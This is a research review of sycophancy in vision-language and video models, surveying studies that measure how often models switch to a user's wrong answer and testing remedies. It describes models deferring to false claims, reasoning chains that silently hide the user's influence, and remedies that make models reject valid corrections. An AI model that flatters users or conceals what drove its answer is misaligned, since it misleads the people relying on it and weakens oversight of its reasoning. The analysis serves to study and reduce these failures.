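| Conviction: the user is absolutely convinced | 17.9 / 23.9 | 14.4 / 42.1 | 9.7 / 9.1 | 53.3 / 42.1 | 24.7 / 1.7 | 24.0 / 23.8 |
| Mean | 43.43 / 43.98 | 40.07 / 51.23 | 17.01 / 23.64 | 59.63 / 54.49 | 36.87 / 10.78 | 39.4 / 36.8 |

The bare statement "The answer is X" had the strongest effect on average and on every model except Mistral-Small-4, which followed a claimed consensus slightly more often. This may be because nothing marks the statement as an opinion. When it comes directly after the options, a model could treat it as part of the exercise, perhaps as an answer to explain. This explanation is less plausible in the two-turn setting, where the statement still had the strongest average effect.

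The researchers also tried three more wordings of each message on a smaller set of single-turn questions. Averaged over its wordings, the statement still moved the most answers (60.4%), followed by authority (46.1%). Wording also mattered, as "It's X" moved 47.3% of answers and "The correct answer is X" moved 68.3%. The order of the weaker messages is uncertain. Conviction came last in the main test but slightly ahead of belief when averaged over the four wordings, so the results don't show that a confident user is less persuasive than a hesitant one.

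The two-turn setting, in which the model's earlier answer is in the context, had opposite effects on different models. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's mean rate of giving in fell from 36.87% to 10.78%, while Claude-Sonnet-4.6's rose from 40.07% to 51.23%. Some of Grok's 1,500 two-turn responses are missing (at most 32, based on the published totals), but its rate would still be below 13% even if it had given in every time in those. About two thirds of Claude's increase came from the pathology questions, where its rate rose from 72.1% to 95.5%. In the two-turn setting, the user's message also contradicts something the model has said, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from that of seeing the earlier answer.

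The pathology results also need some caution because the models were not good at these questions to begin with. They answered between 79 and 99 of the 150 correctly, and guessing would get about 75. If a model knows some answers and has even odds of guessing the rest, it should make about as many lucky guesses as errors. On that assumption, lucky guesses account for about half of Gemini's correct answers and nine tenths of Mistral's. The study also does not describe a neutral repeat of the questions.

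All five models wrote a chain, so these rates can't show whether reasoning made them more resistant. They do show that reasoning wasn't enough to stop the models from giving in. Longer chains didn't consistently help, as the correlation between chain length and giving in was weak, and it was positive for some models and negative for others.

### When the reasoning and the answer differ

A model can reason correctly and then give the user's wrong answer, or agree with the user in its reasoning and still answer correctly. *Talked Out of the Truth* sorts every response given under pressure by whether its reasoning is sycophantic and by its final answer. The ranges cover all five models in both settings.

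| Reasoning | Final answer | Share of a model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Not sycophantic | Correct | 37.4–89.2% |
| Not sycophantic | Another wrong answer | 0.0–1.6% |
| Not sycophantic | The user's wrong answer | 0.0–0.5% |
| Sycophantic | Correct | 0.1–3.3% |
| Sycophantic | Another wrong answer | 0.1–1.5% |
| Sycophantic | The user's wrong answer | 10.7–58.8% |

The label given to the reasoning almost always matched whether the final answer deferred to the user. This is weaker evidence than it appears that a reader could detect deference from the chain alone, because the judges who labelled the reasoning also saw the correct answer, the user's wrong answer, the model's original chain and its final answer under pressure. A judge who knows that the answer has moved to the user's side may be quicker to label the reasoning as corrupted. The instructions also count a chain as sycophantic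 if it reasons validly to the correct answer and then reverses without new evidence, so part of the agreement comes from the definition.

In ClockQA, the judges placed the start of the sycophancy in the model's reading of the clock in 86% to 100% of the sycophantic chains, depending on the model. Such a chain may simply report a different position for the hands, and a reader without the clock or the earlier chain for comparison would have no reason to suspect the user's influence. The percentages are tentative, because no model had more than 17 usable clock questions and human annotators often disagreed about where the sycophancy began. The researchers also searched the chains for phrases typical of reconsidering or conceding, and one model gave in with almost no such language.

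### Tested models as judges

Three of the five tested models also served as judges. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 labelled every response, and Gemini-3-Flash broke ties. The first two disagreed on at least one label in 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of two-turn cases. Most of these disagreements were about where the sycophancy began. Gemini's vote decided only 8.0% of reasoning labels and 4.0% of answer labels in the single-turn setting, and smaller shares in the two-turn setting.

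Using Gemini as the only judge would have given quite different results. It labelled 70.1% of GPT-5.4-Mini's chains as sycophantic, while the other two judges averaged 42.5%. For Claude's chains, Gemini's figure was 31.1% and the other judges' average was 46.0%. The judges did not consistently favour their own reasoning. After allowing for how strict each judge was overall, GPT was about four points lenient towards its own reasoning, Claude was nearly eight points harsh and Gemini was neutral.

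Three of the researchers also labelled 200 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and their majority matched the panel on 97.5% of answer labels and 97% of reasoning labels. The answer rates therefore seem reliable. The check is less informative about the reasoning labels, because the researchers saw the same answers and earlier chains as the judges. It would have been a better test if they had labelled each chain before seeing the final answer.

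### Putting the original chain back

To test whether the chain determines the answer, the researchers took questions on which a model had given in to all five messages. They kept the image and the user's claim, replaced the model's new chain with the correct one it had written without pressure, and had the model produce only a final answer. They could do this for three models, in the single-turn setting.

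On MathVision, 79.2% of the 144 sycophantic answers changed back to the correct one. The rate was 95.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, 93.9% for Grok and 50.0% for GPT-5.4-Mini. On PathVQA, only 31.4% of 102 answers did. GPT's rate fell to 22.0% and Grok's to 44.7%, so the mix of models doesn't explain the drop. (Gemini contributed only five PathVQA responses.) Across both datasets, answers again recovered least often from the bare statement, at 39.6% compared with 62% to 67% for the other messages. The effective samples are smaller than these counts because each question appears up to five times, once per message. The 144 MathVision answers come from only about 29 combinations of model and question.

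The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the corrupted reasoning drives the wrong answer, because the restored chain may contain the correct answer. A mathematics chain usually ends with a result, and often with the matching option, and the paper doesn't describe removing these. A model given a chain that ends with an area of 12 and the answer C can choose C without using any of the earlier steps. In that case, the experiment would show that a model favors an answer in its own words over one from the user, but it would reveal little about whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning.

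Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this alternative with other models and images and found that suggesting the correct answer without any reasoning can produce a larger gain than supplying a clean chain. The restoration experiment therefore needs at least three further versions: the chain without its answer, the answer without its chain, and a plain rerun under pressure to see how many answers recover by chance. Deleting the chain's last line may not be enough to remove the answer, because a chain that describes the cells as elongated already answers a yes/no question about whether they are.

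Copying can't explain all of the results, however. On PathVQA, most answers stayed wrong even when a correct chain came directly before them. If those chains stated or implied the correct answer, a reader would have expected the opposite of the answer given, and the user's claim must have affected that answer without going through the written reasoning.

Swapping the chain in the other direction would also help.

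| | Question alone | Question with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chain written without pressure | Correct answer | The restoration experiment |
| Chain written under pressure | Not tested | The user's wrong answer |

The untested case is a sycophantic chain placed after a question that contains no user claim. If the model still answered incorrectly, the chain would be enough to cause the error without the claim. If it answered correctly, the error would depend on the claim being present. The restoration experiment shows that a good chain can often correct the answer, but it doesn't show that the bad chain caused the error.

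### Naming a cue while following it

A chain that mentions the user's suggestion might still be useful, since a reader would at least know to be careful. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that mention a suggestion are also better at resisting it. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon. A mark in the image, a text hint, or both pointed to a wrong option, while the polygon stayed the same.

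They counted how often the model chose the endorsed wrong option, and how often it did so silently, without mentioning any cue:

silent failures = errors × share of errors that mention no cue

On 50 scenes the model had answered correctly without a cue, the image mark alone produced 44 errors, 40 of them silent. Adding the text hint raised the errors to 49 but cut the silent ones to 6. The model acknowledged the cues more often but also followed them more often. A developer who tracked only silent errors would have seen them fall from 80% to 12% of scenes and might have taken this for an improvement. Three of the four models showed this pattern on polygons, though the researchers chose this comparison as their main one after the fact.

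The explanations were also incomplete. For 35 of the 49 errors, the explanation mentioned only the text hint, and just eight explanations mentioned the image mark. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, similarly found that models rarely mention subtle image cues compared with explicit text cues, even when trained for reasoning. A model that admits the user influenced its answer may therefore also have been influenced by other things. A model can also name a misleading source without treating it as suspect, as VisualTrust's reasoning traces did when they cited the false caption as evidence, which they often did.

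Asking for more disclosure didn't reliably reduce errors. Prompting the model to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues cut silent failures from 6 to 0 on 40 polygon scenes, but the number of errors stayed at 39. On recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors increased in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in three.

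### Citations that the answer doesn't need

Some video models support each step of a chain with a time span and a box around the relevant object. A reader can check whether the cup is really in the box, but not whether the answer depends on it. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested this by blacking out the boxes that a model had cited and asking the question again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. The "cite gap" is the difference between two flip rates:

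Δ = (correct answers lost without the cited boxes) − (correct answers lost without the random boxes)

The experiment used small models, with two or three billion parameters, trained on two kinds of video. In CLEVRER, which has computer-generated scenes of colliding objects, blacking out the cited boxes changed 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for random boxes. In NExT-QA, which uses everyday footage, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%. For a single model trained on both, the gap between cited and random boxes was 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

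An object detector usually agreed with the NExT-QA boxes, so they were not badly placed. The gap was probably small because the training chains cited an object in about two frames, while the object was typically visible in 14 of the 16 frames the model received. Blacking out the cited boxes therefore left the object visible in about twelve frames. When the researchers blacked out the named object in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers changed, against 5.5% for the control. This suggests that the answers depended somewhat on the object but hardly at all on the particular frames cited.

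Removing evidence from the video is a more direct test of its role in the answer than reading the model's written reasoning. But if the model does worse without the evidence, that shows only that the answer depends on those pixels, and the model could use them without relying on the written steps. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the reasoning chains of models that insert pieces of the image into their reasoning. Altering the visual parts hardly changed the answers, while altering the text changed them significantly.

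### When thinking lowers accuracy on video

Writing a reasoning chain can also move a model's answer away from the video when no user is involved. In *When Thinking Drifts*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning on ten video benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when the model reasoned first.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
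|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench (general) | −5.4 | −3.8 | +2.2 |
| Video-MME (general) | −2.7 | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| VideoMMMU (specialist knowledge) | −7.9 | +0.5 | +8.3 |
| MMVU (specialist knowledge) | −5.9 | −3.7 | +3.4 |
| VideoHallucer (hallucination) | −4.4 | −7.7 | +1.6 |
| EventHallusion (hallucination) | −5.0 | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| VSI-Bench (space) | −4.7 | −0.9 | +17.5 |
| TempCompass (time) | −7.5 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
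| TVBench (time) | +2.0 | −2.3 | +5.8 |
| Vinoground (time, group score) | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Average | −4.2 | −2.4 | +3.8 |

Reasoning hurt the two open models on most benchmarks but helped GPT-4o on seven of the ten. Within MVBench, it tended to help with counting actions and to hurt on quick visual judgements, such as whether the scene had changed. These results therefore don't show that reasoning about video is harmful in general, and all of these models are now old. But *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that even large proprietary models became highly susceptible to bias in the question when the visual signal was too weak to confirm an answer.

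The prompt may have contributed to the losses. It instructed the models to hold an internal dialogue with expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm", and encouraged them to reflect on their own reasoning. A model that follows this style closely may abandon a correct initial answer, and a plainer instruction might have led to smaller losses.

Luo and colleagues call the failure "visual thinking drift". A chain introduces a detail that isn't in the video, or relies on an early moment and ignores a later one, and then reasons logically from there. If each step is correct with probability 1 − ε and errors are independent, a chain of *T* steps contains no error with probability

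(1 − ε)ᵀ ≈ 1 − Tε

for small ε. With a 2% chance of error per step, a ten-step chain is free of errors about 82% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never corrects itself and that every error matters. The researchers also argue that the model relies more and more on its own text as the chain grows, so the video's influence weakens. They don't measure this directly.

Their other experiment suggests that chance plays a large part. When a model wrote 20 chains for each question and the most common answer won, accuracy rose clearly in most cases. Voting removes errors that vary from one chain to the next, but not a bias that all the chains share. Some of the drift must therefore be instability, which also means that a single chain is a poor record of how the model usually reaches its answer. (The remedy they propose, Visual Evidence Reward, trains a model to mention relevant visual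 facts in its chain.)

### Planted errors in video reasoning

Zhu, Liang and colleagues tested whether a model detects a false statement in its own reasoning (*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, 2026). They used 100 video clips, averaging about eight seconds, with open-ended questions about what a person could do or would do next. They divided a correct reasoning chain into steps and changed one fact in the first, second or third step, replacing an object, attribute or relation with a false but plausible one. They chose the version to which the model assigned the highest probability. The model then continued from the altered text, with the video still available.

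Another language model sorted the continuations into four groups. Continuations labeled "contamination" accept the false fact or invent visual details to justify it. Those labeled "passive reflection" reach a correct answer without mentioning the error, and those labeled "explicit reflection" reject the error by pointing to the video. The fourth group contains those that became incoherent.

Across five open models, three kinds of error and three positions, contamination ranged from 50% to 93%, while explicit reflection never exceeded 7%. Accuracy fell most, to between 28% and 50%, when the first step contained false objects. It was usually higher when the error came in the third step. The researchers attribute this to the correct text preceding the error, but a late error also has less reasoning left to affect.

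The planted errors reduced accuracy by an uncertain amount, because the published results don't include the same chains continued without an error. Several questions require a prediction, and the models sampled their continuations with some randomness, so some answers would probably have changed even without the errors. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that the models very rarely corrected the errors explicitly.

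The results also show that an answer need not depend on every step in its chain. When the first step contained a false object, Keye-1.5-8B accepted the error in 92% of cases but answered 50% of the questions correctly, so in at least 42% of cases it accepted the error and still answered correctly. This minimum assumes that both figures are majority votes over three attempts. The paper also mentions "pass@3", which usually counts a question as correct if any attempt succeeds, and the overlap could then be smaller. Some of the planted facts may not have mattered to the question.

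The false steps appear in the model's own reasoning, so the model is not deferring to a user when it accepts them. But the results suggest another explanation for the restoration experiment. If models tend to continue from whatever their chain already contains, they will often return to the right answer when given a true chain and move away from it after a false step. Their success with the true chain would then not show that they had checked it against the image.

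## What keeps answers tied to the video without making models refuse correction?

A remedy for deference has to make a model accept fewer false claims while keeping it willing to accept true ones and accurate when nobody disagrees with it. Researchers usually report the effect on false claims and often report accuracy without disagreement, but they test true corrections less often. That test is needed because a model that ignores users would also resist every false claim.

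### Why a flip rate of zero isn't enough

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A user then disputes 20 of the correct answers and gives the right answer to the 30 questions the model missed.

| What the model does | False claims accepted | True corrections accepted | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Always agrees with the user | 20 of 20 | 30 of 30 | 80 |
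| Usually checks the video | 4 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 90 |

The model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero and the lowest final score. If the user were wrong more often, the model that always agrees would have the lowest final score instead.

Let S and C be the shares of false and true claims that a model accepts, as before, and let a₀ be its accuracy before the user speaks. If the user wrongly disputes a share *m* of its right answers and corrects a share *n* of its wrong ones, its final accuracy is

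a = a₀(1 − mS) + (1 − a₀)nC

If a remedy lowers S by ΔS and C by ΔC without changing a₀, it improves the final accuracy only when

a₀ · m · ΔS > (1 − a₀) · n · ΔC

The same remedy can therefore help with careless users and do harm with careful ones.

Some untreated models rarely change their answers under pressure but also resist correction. GPT-4o mini had the lowest average flip rate of the nine models in the main ViSE test. But Zhou and colleagues report in their appendix that when its first answer was wrong and the user disputed it without naming an option, it found the right answer only about 3% of the time. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the largest model gave up far fewer correct answers than the smallest, but it also changed a smaller share of its wrong answers to right ones (10.2%, compared with 20.3%).

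### Telling the model to trust the video

The remedy that is easiest to apply is an instruction at the start of the conversation. Tang and colleagues told models to base their answers strictly on the video, to give it priority over the user's statements, and to "ignore any user attempts to mislead you or provide false feedback". The table shows results on GasVideo-1000 before and after they added this instruction.

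| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate, multiple choice | Flip rate, free-form | Accuracy before pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.80% → 8.67% | 73.91% → 6.89% | 36.07% → 10.60% | 68.79% → 66.89% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71.89% → 64.00% | 91.39% → 82.79% | 55.24% → 49.02% | 64.09% → 65.79% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 44.70% → 35.63% | 27.99% → 30.88% | 62.55% → 40.80% | 59.04% → 59.39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42.83% → 40.78% | 42.00% → 44.22% | 43.72% → 37.50% | 54.72% → 58.59% |
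| LongVU | 28.66% → 27.60% | 28.31% → 22.75% | 28.98% → 31.54% | 52.79% → 53.58% |

The instruction worked very well for Gemini-3-Pro but only modestly for the other models, three of which gave up more correct answers with it on one of the two question formats. Gemini's initial accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 68.8% across all its runs on the benchmark, with and without the instruction, so any drop caused by the instruction is small and may be noise.

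Some of the remaining reversals depended on random sampling. When Tang and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely next token, Gemini's flip rate fell to 5.37% and Qwen3-VL's to 50.79%. (The figures they compare these with match the results for the added instruction, so these runs probably included it too.)

Because the simulated user was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether Gemini checked the video more carefully or paid less attention to the user. A model also can't always follow the instruction, because ignoring only false feedback requires first identifying which feedback is false. If the model has misread the clip, a valid correction will seem misleading.

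Other instructions can raise the flip rate. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to verify its answer against the video again, its average flip rate rose from 44.9% to 52.8%. In cases where the user tentatively endorsed a wrong option, the rate rose from 30.6% to 51.5%. A request to recheck may suggest that the first answer was wrong, much as "Are you sure?" does.

### Training a model to stand firm

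Li and colleagues tested their three remedies on photographs, using both false claims and true corrections. One was a prompt telling the model that it was very confident and had the courage to stand up for what is right. The other two trained the model on synthetic conversations. In some conversations, the model first answers correctly and the user tries to mislead it. In others, it first answers wrongly and the user corrects it. The training favours the right answer in both cases.

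Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the desired replies. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers mixed 1,000 synthetic conversations into about 664,000 of its ordinary training examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the right answer, y⁻ is the wrong one, P₀ is the model before this training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong answer to the right one, compared with P₀. The constant β, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly these shifts count. The training used 10,000 synthetic conversations.

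| Model and remedy | Neutral accuracy | False claims accepted | True corrections accepted | Difference | Corrected from a hint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untreated | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 points | 3.0% |
| with prompt | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 1.4 points | 8.7% |
| with fine-tuning | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% | 16.7 points | 24.6% |
| with DPO | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% | −3.7 points | 0.1% |
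| InternVL-1.5, untreated | 93.2% | 90.6% | 98.6% | 8.0 points | 33.0% |
| with prompt | 93.1% | 77.7% | 94.7% | 17.0 points | 25.5% |
| with fine-tuning | 92.1% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 1.0 point | 16.0% |
| with DPO | 93.7% | 13.2% | 29.7% | 16.5 points | 35.2% |

DPO almost eliminated LLaVA's acceptance of false claims without much effect on its neutral accuracy. However, the DPO-trained model also rejected more than 98% of valid corrections, which a test using only false claims would have missed. By the inequality above, LLaVA without DPO would end up more accurate than the DPO version if users corrected its wrong answers more than about five times as often as they disputed its right ones.

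The best compromises in the table are fine-tuning for LLaVA, and the prompt or DPO for InternVL. These raised the difference between the two acceptance rates, though only to about 17 points. Sensitivity (d′) did not improve in any of the six treated versions, so the remedies seem mostly to have made the models reject claims more often. The comparison is rough because the true and false claims concern different questions. The researchers count true corrections only on questions a model first got wrong, which would be about 100 for InternVL.

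The training task was also harder than the objective suggests. A model can reject a false claim by relying on a correct reading of the picture. But a true correction comes when the model's first reading was wrong, so if it relies on that reading, it will reject the correction too. Training may unavoidably make models somewhat less open to correction, unless the correction leads them to read the picture differently.

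Li and colleagues tried to measure this in the last column, where the user hints at an error without giving the answer. They describe the untreated InternVL as moderately helpful because it corrected 33.0% of its errors after such hints, but a model that switched at random to one of the three remaining options would do equally well. They drew the training conversations from the same dataset as the benchmark questions, though without overlap, and did not test whether the gains extend to other kinds of question.

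### Rewarding the use of evidence

Li and colleagues' training favours the right answer, whatever the model relied on to reach it. Luo and colleagues' Visual Evidence Reward for video also rewards reasoning chains that mention relevant visual facts. In simplified form, a reward of this kind is

R = R(answer) + λ · R(evidence)

where λ sets how much the visual facts count. The aim is to stop long chains from drifting away from the video. The benchmarks Luo and colleagues used to show that drift contain no user who disagrees, so they can't show how a model responds to true or false corrections.

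Mentioning the right facts may not be enough when a user disagrees. A model could report in its reasoning chain that the hand reaches the cup first, accept the user's claim that the door came first, and still receive the evidence part of the reward. Models in the VisualTrust study often noticed details that contradicted a caption and then explained them away.

Training could instead reward resistance to pressure and response to evidence separately. It would need two versions of each conversation. In one, the user objects without adding evidence, and the model earns a point for keeping its correct answer. In the other, new evidence shows that the first answer was wrong, and the model earns a point for changing it.

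| What the model does | Point for resisting pressure | Point for responding to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 1 | 0 |
| Always agrees with the user | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the evidence | 1 | 1 |

With only the first point, a model that never changes its answer would score as well as one that follows the evidence. This design is easier to build for text, where another sentence can supply the evidence. For video, the evidence might be a better view of the same event or frames that the sampler missed. Splitting the reward doesn't guarantee success. Li and colleagues' objective also had separate terms for rejecting false claims and accepting true corrections, but LLaVA still learned to reject nearly everything.

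### Increasing attention to the picture

After fine-tuning or DPO, LLaVA paid more attention to the image in its upper layers. Li and colleagues therefore tried to produce that change directly, without training. Before a layer converts its raw attention scores into weights, their method replaces the score *e* of each image token with

e′ = e + λ|e|

This raises every image score, whether positive or negative, and so increases the image's share of attention. Applying it to all 32 layers of LLaVA cut neutral accuracy from 84.7% to 23.3%, about chance level. Applying it only to the upper layers reduced accuracy much less.

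| Model, upper layers only | Neutral accuracy | False claims accepted | True corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.7% → 88.3% | 94.6% → 64.4% | 98.6% → 67.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 78.0% → 69.7% | 68.8% → 59.6% | 71.4% → 62.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 71.9% → 71.5% | 38.3% → 34.3% | 25.6% → 24.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that too little attention to the image in the upper layers causes sycophancy. Their intervention shows that attention affects how often models give in. But for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, it reduced the influence of true corrections about as much as that of false claims, which suggests that it weakens the user's influence in general. It changed little for BLIP-2, which accepted false claims more readily than true ones both before and after. The researchers also set λ separately for each model, so anyone using the method on a new model would have to tune it again.

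### Fewer frames and altered activations

Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies on video, neither of which requires retraining. The first, key-frame selection, uses a neutral prompt to pick the three frames most relevant to the question. The model then answers from those frames alone. The second, representation steering, changes the model's internal activations while it runs. The table gives flip rates averaged over the seven ViSE scenarios.

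| Model | Untreated | Key frames | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.9% | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| InternVL 2.5-8B | 30.3% | 17.5% | 6.3% |
| InternVL 2.5-26B | 21.0% | 15.8% | not reported |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.1% | 50.5% | 3.2% |

The choice of frames matters. Three frames drawn at random from the beginning, middle and end of each video raised Qwen's average flip rate to 49.7%. Selecting frames also helps when the input is longer. With 30 selected frames, the flip rate after a flat rejection was 21.8%, compared with 17.9% with three selected frames and 57.7% without selection.

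Key frames also made InternVL's attention more even across the video. Without selection, the model attended disproportionately to the first frame. Key frames shrank the gap between that frame and the others by 41%. But selection barely helped LLaVA-OneVision. It also did little for Qwen when the user named the correct option and tentatively doubted it, lowering the flip rate only from 60.5% to 59.3%.

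On neutral questions, key frames reduced accuracy by 3.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 points for InternVL. The loss could be larger for questions about duration, which depend on what happens between the frames. The neutral selection prompt could also prevent the model from checking a correction, for example if the user says that the answer is visible at second seven but the selector has already discarded that moment.

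For steering, Zhou and colleagues ran 100 separate videos with a neutral prompt and with one that pressured the model. They then compared the average activations *h* at each layer and subtracted the difference during later answers:

v = mean(h with pressure) − mean(h without pressure)

h′ = h − α · v/‖v‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. (The appendix describes a variant that removes part of the activation along the ten main directions of difference.) Neutral accuracy fell by about two points for both Qwen and InternVL.

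LLaVA-OneVision's flip rate fell to 0.00% in five of the seven scenarios, but a model that ignored all objections would get the same result. The direction *v* separates prompts with pressure from prompts without it. True corrections also involve a user who disagrees, so subtracting *v* could suppress the model's response to any disagreement.

The explanation that steering removes a "sycophancy direction" is also weakest for LLaVA-OneVision, the model on which steering had its largest effect. At the best layer, its activations with and without pressure differed along *v* by only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for InternVL and 1.67 for Qwen. A steering strength (α) of 0.25 gave the results in the table, but at 1.0 the flip rate after a flat rejection was 54.0%, almost the same as without steering. The tuning results are flip rates in the same seven scenarios, so the best setting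 may look better here than it would on new questions. Zhou and colleagues did not report LLaVA-OneVision's neutral accuracy with steering, or how often any steered model accepted a correction.

### Asking again without the conversation

Another approach is to keep the user's words away from the model when it rereads the image. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration. When a user explicitly disagrees, the system removes the conversation and the model's earlier answer, then has the model judge the image five times from scratch. The majority verdict replaces the original answer only if it has enough votes.

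They tested it by having models label images "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", using 1,264 images from one dataset and 600 from another. They compared it with a structured prompt that makes the model describe the action, intent and consequences before judging. The table gives the share of judgements that changed after the user disagreed, counting both correct and incorrect changes.

| Model and dataset | Untreated | Structured prompt | Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration |
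|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Moralise | 27.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Moralise | 6.2% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, Moralise | 65.6% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MM-MoralBench | 15.8% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MM-MoralBench | 6.7% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, MM-MoralBench | 61.0% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

Arbitration reduced the rate in all six cases, but the structured prompt more than doubled it in one. The test of the structured prompt was also easier, because the user's follow-up message said that disagreement should not affect the judgement unless the image supported it.

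Having the model reread the video without the conversation probably matters more than taking a vote. In ViSE, a majority vote over three answers written under pressure left Qwen's flip rate almost unchanged, at 44.7%. Voting over fresh readings corrects random errors but reinforces a consistent misreading. If each reading is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

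With arbitration, a user can trigger a new reading of the image but can't influence its result. A true correction and a false one lead to the same five questions about the same image, whatever reasons the user gives, so the system can fix an error only if the model reads the image differently the second time.

The results for InternVL on Moralise show how much correction this can prevent. Without arbitration, the model gave up 61.4% of its correct judgements and changed 72.2% of its wrong ones. Those figures imply that about 39% of its first judgements were wrong. With arbitration, only 7.0% of all judgements changed. Even if every change had been a correction, the model would have corrected at most 18% of its errors, a figure Rabby and colleagues don't give. Whether a judgement counts as an error also depends on the datasets' moral labels, which people may dispute more than the order of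 two actions.

A fresh context also removes information that the question may need. It works well for moral judgement of a single image because the question can stand alone. A question like "What did he do with it?" can't be understood on its own, and neither could the ambiguous instructions in Cecchinato and colleagues' robot dialogues. A system could first rewrite the question in full and turn a user's objection into a neutral request, such as "Describe what happens at second seven." This would keep useful directions without presenting the user's conclusion as fact, although a mistake in the rewriting could bring the false claim back.

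### Withholding content that conflicts with the video

DEAR, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose for misleading captions in VisualTrust, removes content more selectively. It has three steps:

1. A separate checker looks for conflicts in the evidence without seeing any earlier answer.
2. If it finds one, a selector judges which evidence is relevant and credible, then hides selected content in the video.
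3. A reader answers the question from the edited video in a new context, without seeing the conflict report or the reasons for hiding anything.

The reader receives the original video if the checker finds no conflict. If the selector hides a false caption, that caption can't lead the reader to explain away the evidence against it.

On 500 videos, DEAR raised the accuracy of three proprietary models under misleading captions from 47.2–64.0% to 81.8–85.2%. The share of answers that matched the false caption fell from 34.4–50.8% to 11.6–15.0%, and accuracy on videos without a caption did not fall. DEAR requires more computation because even a video with no conflict needs both a check and an answer.

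A simpler system that erased every added caption would be a useful comparison for DEAR. The four proprietary models in the main VisualTrust test all scored above 90% without captions, so such a system might beat DEAR when captions are misleading. But it would lose the benefit of accurate captions, and DEAR should do better there because its selector can keep them rather than automatically favoring pictures over words.

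The headline results cover misleading captions and videos without captions, so they don't show whether DEAR keeps answers tied to the video without making models refuse correction. When a model misreads a scene and an accurate caption contradicts it, the checker will report a conflict, and the selector may hide the caption that would have corrected the error. A user's valid correction would pose the same problem, though DEAR's results concern on-screen text, not objections in conversation.

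### Which remedies have faced a true correction?

| Remedy | Tested on | Evidence about true corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to trust the video | Video | None |
| Key-frame selection | Video | None with the remedy applied |
| Representation steering | Video | None with the remedy applied |
| DEAR | Captions on video | Headline results omit accurate captions |
| Confidence prompt, fine-tuning and DPO | Photographs | Acceptance fell in all six cases |
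| More attention to the image | Photographs | Acceptance fell in all three models |
| Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration | Moral judgements of images | Only the overall rate of change, which implies a large loss for one model |

Every remedy that researchers have tested directly with true corrections made models less likely to accept them, by between about one and 97 percentage points. That is a good reason not to assume that models still accept corrections as readily under the video remedies. Testing this would take fairly little work, because Zhou and colleagues already record when an untreated model turns a wrong answer into a right one. They could repeat that count with key frames or steering, and add a message in which the user names the right option and the moment in the video that shows it.
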